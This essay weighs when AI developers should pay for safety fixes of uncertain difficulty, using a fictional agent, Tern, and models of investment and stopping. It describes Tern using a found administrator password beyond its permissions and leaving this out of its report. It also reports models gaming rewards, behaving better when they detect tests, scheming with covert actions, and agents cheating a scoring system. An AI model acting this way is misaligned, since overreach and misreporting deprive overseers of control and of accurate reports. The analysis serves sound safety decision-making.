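# When AI developers should make costly safety fixes of unknown difficulty

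## The decision a developer faces when it finds a safety fault

Safety remediation is the work a developer does to remove or reduce a safety fault that it knows of or suspects. In AI, the fault is usually a tendency in the behaviour of a model, usually a large one, such as misleading users or taking unauthorised actions. Engineers can seldom trace such a tendency to a line of code, so they often begin a fix without knowing how long it will take or whether they will ever finish. The developer must still decide when to start spending money on a fix, while its rivals continue to build models.

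Other businesses faced versions of this problem before AI developers did. A firm that funds a project of unknown length faces one, as does a carmaker that learns of a defect and has to decide when to issue a recall. The problem became practical for AI developers in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest, each held back models or paused training while they worked on faults.

### A model that exceeds its permissions

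In this fictional example, a laboratory plans to release a model called Tern in three weeks. Tern is an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, with whatever files, programs and accounts a customer lets it use. Before release, testers give it 2,000 such tasks inside a simulated company, each with written limits on what it may access. Tern exceeds those limits in 40 tasks, or 2 percent.

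In one of the 40 runs, the testers asked Tern to repair a billing program and allowed it to change only that program. The problem was in a second program, which was sending bad data. Tern found an administrator's password in a settings file, logged in with it, and changed the second program. It then reported that billing now worked but did not mention the password.

The run harmed nobody, and a busy customer might have liked the result, which is part of what makes the decision difficult. Tern's predecessor gave up on hard tasks, so the laboratory trained Tern to persist, and that persistence may lead it to overreach when no permitted route is left. OpenAI met the same trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits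 that users set.

The laboratory has spent $400 million training Tern. It expects $30 million of profit for each week Tern is on sale, and it believes its nearest rival will have a comparable model in ten weeks.

### Five choices and what they cost

The laboratory can ship Tern as it is. It can also ship Tern with a stopgap, a quick measure that limits harm without removing the cause. Here the stopgap is a classifier, a smaller model that checks each action before Tern takes it and blocks those that seem to fall outside the task. On the logs of the 40 bad runs, the classifier stops 30 of them. It also interrupts 3 percent of legitimate tasks.

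Retraining targets the cause. Engineers would return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They would repair the practice tasks that rewarded overreach and run the stage again, which they guess would take eight weeks. The laboratory could instead hold the release while its staff investigate, without committing to a particular fix. The most drastic choice is to stop training Tern's successor as well, since it is learning from the same practice tasks.

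| Choice | Compute | Staff | Revenue | Lead over the rival | What the laboratory can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | None | None | Full, from week 3 | 7 weeks | The release, but no harm already done |
| Ship with the classifier | Small | 10 engineers for 3 weeks | Slightly less, from interrupted tasks | 7 weeks | The release and the classifier, but no harm that the classifier failed to stop |
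| Retrain, then ship | $50 million | 60 people for 8 weeks | $150 million lost over 5 weeks | 2 weeks | It can go back to the old Tern, but the money and the weeks are gone |
| Hold and investigate | Small | 20 people | $30 million lost per week after week 3 | One week less for each week after week 3 | It can end the hold any day, but lost weeks stay lost |
| Stop training the successor too | $8 million a week in idle chips | Most of the training team | Later sales of the successor | Falls on the next model | It can resume from the last checkpoint |

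The choices combine. The laboratory could ship with the classifier and retrain at the same time, then swap the new version in.

Real costs vary about as widely as these. A developer that notices a fault early loses little compute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, discarded three days of one model's training in February 2026 after its staff saw the model gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for roughly a month. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. During a later delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 further employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The dozens who had moved before them came mainly from the teams that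 train and run the models. These employees would otherwise have been building the next product, so the company gives up more than their salaries.

Of the developer's possible losses, its lead over rivals is the hardest to value. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude for roughly six months while it was unsure of the model's safety. A delay that long would put Tern on the market about four months after its rival.

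A hold also provides less safety than it seems to, because the laboratory's staff would go on using Tern, which could still access the laboratory's passwords. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Stopping training addresses more of the risk, and the laboratory need not stop all of it. OpenAI kept many of its workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized safety work in the move.

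The table omits the $400 million that the laboratory has already spent on Tern. That money is a sunk cost, an expense that no later decision can recover, so the choice should depend only on what Tern will earn and what damage it will do from now on. The same rule applies once retraining has begun. Halfway through, the laboratory has already spent $25 million on compute, and it should ask only whether the likely results justify the remaining weeks of retraining.

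Sunk costs and irreversible outcomes are different, though people often confuse them. Retraining sinks a lot of money, but the old Tern stays on disk and the laboratory can return to it. Shipping sinks no money, and if customers reach Tern through the laboratory's servers, the laboratory can switch it off again. (It can't if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone may keep a copy.) But a database that Tern has deleted at a customer's site may be gone for good. Shipping therefore costs nothing today but risks the outcome that is hardest to undo, while the worst result of a failed retraining is a large bill. This asymmetry is one reason to investigate before shipping. The option value of waiting, which is the gain from delaying an unrecoverable expense until more is known, is a matching reason to investigate before retraining.

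### Four things the laboratory does not know

The laboratory lacks four separate kinds of information it needs to decide, and it may learn about one without learning anything about the others.

The 2 percent figure measures how often Tern overreaches, not how much damage it does. If all 40 runs resemble the billing repair, customers will grumble. If Tern would also delete a backup in its way, a single run could ruin a company. To judge the harm, the staff should read the 40 logs, build tasks in which overreach would do serious damage, and perhaps let a few customers try Tern on systems whose loss would matter little. They would not learn how serious the harm is from eight weeks of retraining. Early judgements of harm can also be wrong. In its risk report of April 2026, Anthropic noted that its model Claude Mythos Preview would take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not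 think that this significantly raised the risks under review. Later, after several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known faults could be.

The laboratory cannot learn from logs how difficult the fix is, meaning how much effort it would take to complete. To find out, it has to start work, at least on a small scale, by repairing some of the practice tasks, retraining a small copy of Tern for a few days and seeing whether the rate changes. It can try a fix before it fully understands the fault. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning it had found in those incidents and could not identify a single root cause. But the behaviour had declined over successive models, which Anthropic tentatively attributed to changes in its training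 tasks.

Some faults may have no fix, in which case the difficulty is infinite. Developers working on a fix can't easily tell whether it will take very long or is impossible, since in both cases the eighth week ends without a result. Continuing eventually works in the first case but is wasted effort in the second. Tern may have such a fault. If its persistence and overreach are one disposition, training that removes the overreach will bring back the model that gave up. The laboratory should therefore limit what it will spend on the fix and have a plan that works without it. For example, it could sell Tern only to customers whose own systems enforce the permissions, so that nothing depends on Tern's restraint. There is similar doubt about whether anyone can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models. Mills reports that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree over this, and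 that some of the doubters want companies to stop training new ones.

Suppose, finally, that the retrained Tern passes all 2,000 tests. It may still overreach sometimes. One reason is that when a test finds no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the 95 percent confidence level). For 2,000 runs, that is 0.15 percent. If customers give Tern a million long tasks a week, up to about 1,500 of them could still end in overreach, compared with 20,000 before the fix.

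The weaker part of that calculation is its assumption that Tern behaves in tests as it does at work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Retraining might make matters worse if Tern learns to recognise the simulated company and behave well only there. Held-out tests, which use situations that were not in the training, are a partial remedy. Anthropic reports that three kinds of alignment training each reduced misaligned behaviour on such tests. But it also rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, in which the model from the incident did severe harm about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that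 the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for real systems. Doubt about whether Tern's fix has worked is therefore a reason to commission new tests from people who did not build the fix, release Tern to a few customers at a time, and leave the classifier on. More retraining would not remove the doubt, because the laboratory would have to judge the result with the same tests.

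### What is best for the developer and what is best for everyone

Even with all four answers, the laboratory and the public could want different things. The standard way to compare the choices is by their expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose that Tern has an 8 percent chance of causing a serious incident in its first year without a safeguard, and that the classifier cuts this to 2 percent. An incident would do $15 billion of damage, of which the laboratory would bear $2 billion in compensation, fines and lost customers. The laboratory's expected loss is then $160 million without a safeguard and $40 million with the classifier, so adding the classifier is an easy decision. Retraining costs $200 million ($50 million of compute and five weeks of profit), and even if it were certain to succeed,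 it would save the laboratory only the remaining $40 million. A laboratory that considered only its own finances would therefore ship with the classifier and not retrain.

For society as a whole, the remaining expected harm is 2 percent of $15 billion, or $300 million, so a fix that is certain to work is worth its $200 million cost. If retraining works with probability *p* and the laboratory pays the full cost either way, it is worthwhile only when *p* × $300 million exceeds $200 million, which requires *p* to be above two-thirds. The public interest therefore favours many fixes that the developer would decline, though not all of them.

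Discounting, which means counting a future sum for less than the same sum today, barely changes these figures. At 10 percent a year, $300 million of expected harm six months away counts as about $286 million now. If the harm were ten years away, it would count as about $116 million, and retraining would no longer be worth its cost even if it were certain to fix the fault. The discount rate can therefore matter a lot when a fault takes years to cause harm.

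*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons that help explain why the laboratory would bear so little of the loss. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, such as a firm that never bought Tern but whose server Tern broke into. The paper compares this to a car with bad brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so it would not bear any losses from a catastrophe beyond that amount.

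The laboratory also knows more than its customers and regulators, because only it has seen the 40 runs. Customers won't pay extra to repair a fault they have never heard of, and a regulator can't order the repair. Askell and colleagues add that the company may be overconfident about its system, in which case it will invest too little in safety even by its own standards.

Developers share some of the risk. A bad incident with Tern would bring distrust and perhaps new rules to all of them, and Tern's maker would bear only part of the harm. Its own careful work also would not protect it if a rival's model caused the incident. If being first is worth a lot, each company has a further reason to save time on safety and to expect the others to do the same.

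There are also reasons against the delay. The $200 million is the laboratory's cost, and society's loss may be larger or smaller. Society loses nothing when profit moves to a rival for five weeks, but customers lose the use of Tern. If they switch to a rival model with the same fault and no classifier, the delay may add to the harm. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company does the most good at the front of the field, where it can influence others to adopt its practices, though he grants that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Because this argument is convenient for a developer, the developer has reason to check whether it holds for the particular rival and fault.

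Companies also care about things other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume otherwise in order to study a bad case, but say they do not find the assumption plausible. In the Tern example, $260 million of the remaining $300 million of expected harm falls on outsiders. Even with a fix that is certain to work, the laboratory would have to value each dollar of outsiders' losses at about 62 cents of its own before retraining paid for itself.

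## Estimating how hard a fix will be, and when to stop trying

The laboratory guessed that retraining Tern would take eight weeks, which comes to about 110 researcher-months with 60 people working. But nobody there has removed this fault from a model like Tern before, and an honest engineer might say the work could take anywhere from five researcher-months to more than 500. Economists call this technical uncertainty because only work on the fix can narrow the range. The width of the range matters as much as the guess in the middle, because it determines how much the laboratory should conclude from each month without a fix.

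### A belief spread over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt built a simple model of problems such as nuclear fusion, where nobody can say how much work remains even to the nearest factor of ten. He presented it in essays that followed a talk he gave in Oxford in July 2014. In the model, each problem has a fixed difficulty. Effort achieves nothing until the total reaches that difficulty, and then the problem is completely solved.

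Someone who does not know the order of magnitude can give each one the same probability. If the fix for Tern needs between 1 and 1,000 researcher-months, there is a one-third chance that it needs 1 to 10, a one-third chance that it needs 10 to 100, and a one-third chance that it needs more. In general, if *x* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *y* the highest, the chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is

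ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success, here ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10 percentage points. Going from 1 researcher-month to 2 adds 10 points, and so does going from 500 to 1,000. Returns like these are logarithmic, since each equal step towards success costs twice as much as the step before it.

On this belief, the planned 110 researcher-months would have a 68 percent chance of fixing Tern. Retraining was worthwhile for society only if that chance was above two-thirds, so the plan barely qualifies, and even slight doubt about whether a fix exists would put it below the threshold.

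Now suppose that the laboratory has spent 10 researcher-months without success. It has ruled out every difficulty below 10, and its belief is spread evenly over the two remaining orders of magnitude. Doubling the effort to 20 succeeds with probability ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15 percent, up from 10 percent for the first doubling because less of the range remains. But this doubling takes 10 researcher-months and the first took one, so the chance of success per researcher-month has dropped from about 10 percent to about 1.5 percent.

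In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates a problem's tractability as *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance that a total effort of *y* would solve it and *z* is the effort so far. For fusion, he guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that a hundredfold increase in total effort would have a 50 percent chance of finding it. These guesses give about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He thought his simplifying assumptions mostly introduced errors of a factor of two or three, which would still leave fusion looking worthwhile.

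Because of the logarithm, the estimate is not very sensitive to *y*. If the laboratory has spent 10 researcher-months and raises its worst case from 1,000 to 10,000, its estimate of tractability falls by only a third. Halving *p* halves the estimate. Tern's engineers should therefore argue less about how bad the worst case is and more about whether a fix exists.

The model fails at both ends of its range, more seriously at the upper end. If some of the work has a known length, such as three weeks to rerun a stage of training, the lower end can't be near zero. At the upper end, the model allows no difficulty above 1,000 researcher-months, so after 500 have failed, it gives a 100 percent chance that the next 500 will succeed. A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has a long tail and no upper end. Under it, the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds stays the same however much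 work the team has already done. But it still implies that enough effort would succeed.

The numbers change a lot if the fault might be unfixable. In the last two columns below, the laboratory starts out 75 percent sure that a fix exists.

| Researcher-months spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if a fix certainly exists | Belief that a fix exists, starting from 75% | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, given that belief |
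|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 15% | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 500 | 100% | 23% | 23% |

The bottom row no longer shows false certainty. The chance per doubling still rises slowly, but each doubling takes more work, so the chance per researcher-month falls from 1 percent after 10 researcher-months to about 0.05 percent after 500. At some point that chance is too low to justify paying for more work.

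### When to give up on a fault that may have no fix

A simpler model of the work helps to find that point. Suppose that a fault is fixable with probability *p*. If it is fixable, work succeeds at a hazard rate λ, which means that the chance of success in any short time d*t*, given none so far, is λd*t*. If it is not fixable, work never succeeds.

Let *p*₀ be the team's belief before it starts. After *t* months without success, there are two possibilities. Either the fault is fixable and the team has been unlucky, which had a probability of *p*₀e^(−λ*t*), or the fault is unfixable, which had a probability of 1 − *p*₀. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of both:

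*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−λ*t*) / (*p*₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*₀).

The odds that the fault is fixable, *p*/(1 − *p*), are easier to follow than the probability *p*. They start at *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) and are multiplied by e^(−λ) every month.

Let *B* be the benefit of a fix and *c* the running cost per month. Working for a short time d*t* brings an expected gain of *p*λ*B*d*t* and costs *c*d*t*, so the team should continue until *p* falls to *c*/(λ*B*). It doesn't need to look further ahead, because *p* can only fall while the work hasn't succeeded, so if the next week isn't worth its cost, no later week will be. Halac, Kartik and Liu derive the same stopping belief in *Contests for Experimentation* for several people working on one uncertain project, assuming no discounting. Their *Contracts for Experimentation* applies the test period by period, comparing the cost of work with the belief multiplied by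 the success rate.

A smaller fault than Tern's might have *p*₀ = 0.6, λ = 0.5 a month, *B* = $8 million and *c* = $1 million. The stopping belief is then 1/(0.5 × 8), or 25 percent. The odds start at 1.5 and have to fall to one-third, a factor of 4.5, so the team stops after ln 4.5 / 0.5, or about 3.0 months. Its belief that the fault is fixable falls from 60 percent to 48, 36 and 25 percent after one, two and three months without success. The chance that it succeeds before stopping is 0.6 × (1 − 1/4.5), or 47 percent.

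The expected net gain from this policy is about $1.6 million. A team that wouldn't give up until a year had passed would instead have an expected loss of $1.2 million, mostly from paying for months of work on faults that nobody could fix. The drawback of stopping on time is a 13 percent chance of abandoning a fixable fault.

Past spending is a sunk cost, so the rule doesn't include it. Three months of failure are a reason to stop only because they lower *p*.

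A faster team does not always work longer before giving up. At λ = 1, the team in the example would stop after 2.4 months, because a fast team that has found nothing has good evidence that there is nothing to find. At λ = 0.25, it would stop after 1.6 months, because it makes too little progress for the money. A larger benefit justifies working longer. If *B* doubles to 16, the team should work for 4.7 months. A developer that counts only its own share of the harm will therefore stop earlier than the public would want, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

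The rule's weak point is λ, which a team facing an unfamiliar fault will not know. Suppose the team gives equal odds to λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, so that a fixable fault would take an average of two months or twenty. After three months of failure, its belief that a fix exists has fallen only to 45 percent, because slow progress explains the failure almost as well as impossibility does. Yet the team should have stopped after about 0.9 months. By then, if a fix exists, it is probably the slow kind, and the expected gain from another month no longer covers the cost. The team should therefore track its chance of success in the next month, because its confidence that the fault is fixable can stay high long after the work is no longer worthwhile.

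### When to return to an abandoned approach

So far we have assumed a single approach to the fix, but engineers usually have several. For Tern, they could repair the practice tasks that rewarded overreach, or train the model on written rules about permissions, and if neither worked they could think of something else. If repairing the tasks doesn't help, the engineers can't tell whether they chose a bad approach or the problem is hard.

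*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses this ambiguity. In its model, a solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to come up with a new approach, which is valid or flawed independently of the others. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a high hazard rate if the problem is easy and at a low rate if it is hard. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. It has one unit of effort to divide among its approaches at each moment, and prefers to succeed sooner.

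If the solver knew the difficulty, it would give each approach the same fixed amount of effort, then abandon it for good if it hadn't worked and start a new one. That amount is larger if starting a new approach takes a lot of resources, and smaller if valid approaches succeed quickly.

Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best policy uses effort thresholds that rise with the number of approaches. The solver works on its first approach up to the first threshold, then pays for a second approach and gives it the same effort. If that also fails, the solver returns to the first approach and splits its effort equally between the two until both reach the next threshold, and only then pays for a third.

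In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver works on its first approach until time 1.06, on its second until 2.12, and then on both until 2.25, when it starts a third. By Wu's formulas, the solver thinks the first approach is 41 percent likely to be valid when it switches to the second. After the second has failed too, the first approach's chance rises to 43 percent, because the solver now thinks the problem is probably hard (69 percent, up from 60), and on a hard problem a valid approach could easily have produced nothing yet.

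The old approach's expected success rate has fallen slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516, because if it is valid it probably works slowly. The starting rate for an untried approach has fallen more, from 1.05 when the solver left the old approach to 0.98 now. The solver would also still have to spend resources on starting one.

If "hard" means impossible, the solver eventually stops looking for new approaches. If it only means slow to solve, the solver never stops, even when it would have refused to start had it known the problem was hard. This is because, after a long enough run of failures, it concludes that all its existing approaches are flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem's difficulty, so the solver's estimate of that difficulty drifts back to its starting point, and a new approach again seems worth looking for.

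An AI developer shouldn't copy that persistence. In Wu's model, the only downside of work is delay, whereas a developer pays for engineers and chips every month, so it also has to check that its best available approach has a high enough success rate to justify the expense. Wu's basic version also assumes that approaches fail independently, but two ways of retraining Tern could both fail because Tern's persistence and overreach are one disposition. Wu does relax some other assumptions. For example, if some approaches look more promising than others, the solver starts with those, and may then return to old approaches even when it knows how difficult the problem is.

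Wu also considers a solver who works for someone else, such as an entrepreneur with an investor. The solver does the work of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward, and so stays with each approach for too long and tries too few. The investor has reason to offer the solver a larger share for early success, which encourages a wide search from the start. But as both grow pessimistic, the investor may need to raise the share to keep the search going, so under the best contract the share can both rise and fall over time. A laboratory that judges its safety team only by whether the fault is gone could have the same problem. Its engineers might keep refining their current method because starting again is unpleasant and mostly benefits other people.

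### What a passed test is worth

Wu's solver knows at once when it has succeeded. Tern's engineers would have only a test result.

Suppose a fix has a 40 percent chance of working, and the test passes every fix that works and 30 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 fixes, 40 work and pass, and 18 of the other 60 also pass. A pass therefore raises the engineers' confidence from 40 percent to 40/58, or 69 percent. If they stop work at the first pass, there is a 31 percent chance that the fault remains.

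Passing a second test with the same error rate would raise confidence to 88 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests have the same blind spot, for example because the model recognises both as tests, confidence stays at 69 percent. Improving the original test can raise confidence more than adding a second one. If the original let through only 5 percent of failed fixes, a single pass would give 93 percent confidence.

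A test that passes some fixes that don't work becomes more dangerous when a team tries many fixes. If only 5 percent of candidate fixes work and the test passes 30 percent of those that don't, a fix that passes has only a 15 percent chance of working. A team that tries fixes until one passes will usually end up with one that doesn't work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in handing safety research to AI agents. The agents' results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the developer wrongly confident that the next model is aligned. The paper distinguishes this from the case where the developer finds no solution and knows it. Tern would keep the classifier on and the customer list short if it knew it had no working fix, but it could lift both restrictions if it wrongly believed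 it had one.

### How well trained fixes have held up

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to train away scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other aim. They measured scheming by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

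The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction, though a few serious failures remained. OpenAI also ran an internal test using conversations that resemble real use, in which a model might, for instance, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception on that test fell by just over half, from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. The tests differ in what they measure and how, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that had run only the first test would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

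One possible reason for the gap is that the models noticed they were being tested, which they did more often after the training. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and fell when they inserted such remarks. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test. OpenAI adds that ordinary training for capability also makes models more aware of tests, so a laboratory can't avoid the problem by leaving out the anti-scheming training. The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce covert actions, but much weaker evidence of by how much.

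In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for fixes to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (gaming a measure of success). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed across three to five benchmarks.

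For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the audits in which another AI model improvised conversations to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours per idea to devise methods for seven of the failures. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance because the scores are noisy. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, agents exploited the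 noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

The study suggests that the running cost *c* has fallen sharply for some faults. At about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, plus the chips. At that price, the stopping rule justifies a very long search. But the ten successes out of ten can't be used to estimate *p*₀ for a newly discovered fault, because Chen and colleagues selected measurable failures that researchers had already studied widely, and paired each with a model that had plenty of room to improve.

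They also found that progress on a single benchmark can be misleading. One team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it closed 2 percent and widened the gap by 12 percent, respectively. In larger runs on another failure, each also optimising one benchmark, almost none of the gain carried over.

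Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues audited four of the deception methods on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that returns may be logarithmic and only look flat on a linear scale, or that the benchmarks provided no more useful information. They tested four methods on each of two failures, which is too few to decide, so the results are at most a hint that Cotton-Barratt's curve describes the repair of AI models.

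The study's safeguard was too coarse to catch the fixes' side effects, because it rejected a method only if a general ability fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the statistical margin, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. A loss of that size would matter commercially for a product like Tern, which customers buy to carry out instructions.

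Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the training data and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. So fast progress is not limited to small models, at least for faults that an automated audit can provoke in a short conversation.

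Tern's overreach appears during long tasks, so each attempt at a fix would take far longer to score than in the study. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures for that reason. They also did not check whether their fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that probably caused Tern's fault. The laboratory should therefore assume a much lower λ than the study's few hours imply, and repeat the 2,000 tasks whenever it trains the repaired model further.

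## Starting a fix now or waiting to learn more

A stopping rule sets when the laboratory should quit working on a fault, but the laboratory may also be able to wait before starting. It could sell Tern with the classifier, keep the $50 million of compute that retraining would use, and reconsider in six months. Whether the delay makes sense depends largely on where the missing information will come from.

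### Why a positive expected return may not be enough

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that the investment rule business students learn fails when a firm can't get its money back and can put off the decision. The rule is to invest in a project when its expected returns, discounted to the present, at least equal its cost.

His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, the factory's expected output is worth $1,100, so building it today is worth a net $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 today. That is $86 more, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less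 than $642.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) treat this option value of waiting at book length in *Investment under uncertainty*. The case for waiting depends on four conditions. The expense has to be irreversible, because a firm that could recover its money would risk little by starting. The firm has to be able to delay, because the ordinary rule is correct for a now-or-never investment. News that could change the decision has to arrive during the delay, and it has to be worth more than the firm loses by waiting.

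For a project whose value fluctuates from year to year, Pindyck's formulas give the ratio of value *V* to cost *I* at which the firm should invest:

*V*/*I* = *b*/(*b* − 1), where *b* = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √([(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²).

Here *r* is the interest rate, σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations, and δ is the cost of delay, meaning the income a firm gives up by waiting a year, as a share of the project's value. If *r* and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, then *b* is 2, and the project must be worth twice its cost. If δ is 8 percent, it only needs to be worth 1.4 times its cost.

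The main drawback of delaying a safety fix is the harm the fault does in the meantime. If a year of harm equals half the total value of the fix, the required ratio falls to 1.04, which is almost the ordinary rule. The option value of waiting can therefore be a good reason to postpone fixing a mild fault, but it gives little reason to leave a harmful one alone.

### What work reveals and what time reveals

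Unlike the widget maker, who is unsure of its return, a developer with a safety fault is often less sure of the cost. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) shows that whether to start or wait then depends on what makes the cost uncertain. Technical uncertainty can be resolved only by working on the project. Input-cost uncertainty comes from the prices of labour and materials, and from regulations that change how much of them the job needs. These prices and regulations change whether or not the firm is working.

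Suppose a fix brings a benefit of 70 whenever the developer completes it, and costs either 40 or 120 with equal probability. The expected cost is 80, so a developer that considered only the average would reject the fix.

If the uncertainty is technical and spending the first 10 reveals the true cost, the developer should start. Half the time, it finds that the cost is 40, spends the remaining 30 and ends up 30 ahead. The other half, it finds that the cost is 120 and stops, having lost 10. Starting is therefore worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = +10. Waiting has no advantage, because the developer would know no more in a year than it does today.

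Now suppose that the developer has to commit the whole cost at once, and that the cost depends on something outside its control, such as the price of chips, which will settle in a year whatever the developer does. Fixing the fault now is worth 70 − 80 = −10. Waiting a year, and then fixing it only if the cost is 40, is worth ½ × 30 / 1.1, or about 13.6 at a 10 percent discount rate, minus the harm the fault causes that year. Waiting is better than fixing now unless that harm exceeds about 23.6.

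Pindyck's general rule is to invest as long as the expected cost of completing the project, *K*, is below a critical level. In his model, *K* changes over time according to

d*K* = −*I* d*t* + β√(*IK*) d*z* + γ*K* d*w*,

where *I* is now the rate of spending, d*z* and d*w* are unrelated random shocks, β measures technical uncertainty and γ measures input-cost uncertainty. When the firm spends nothing, the β term vanishes but the γ term keeps moving the cost. If all the uncertainty is technical, the firm should therefore either start now or drop the project, since an expected cost that is too high today will still be too high next year.

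Pindyck applied the rule to American utilities that were deciding, at the end of 1982, whether to start or continue building nuclear plants. The accident at Three Mile Island had happened about three years earlier, and construction costs were rising sharply. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and was expected to cost an average of $1,435 to build. Construction was expected to take ten years, and Pindyck used a real interest rate of 4.5 percent. The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have built.

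| Technical uncertainty (standard deviation of total cost) | Steady input costs | Input costs fluctuate by 7% a year | Input costs fluctuate by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17% of expected cost | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46% of expected cost | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

With steady input costs, the average plant was worth building, and technical uncertainty strengthened the case for building it. If input costs fluctuated by 7 percent, the utility should have waited. At 20 percent, it should have stopped work even on plants up to about 40 percent complete, assuming it could stop for free and resume later. Most of the fluctuation came from unpredictable changes in regulation.

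The results fit the decisions of several utilities, which cancelled plants that were between 5 and 50 percent complete. The average figures can't justify cancelling the Zimmer plant, which was more than 90 percent complete, though its remaining cost may have been far above average. Pindyck's estimate of the fluctuations is imprecise. He had six years of data, and his estimate was 7 or 20 percent depending on how far the utilities should have expected the recent rise in costs to continue.

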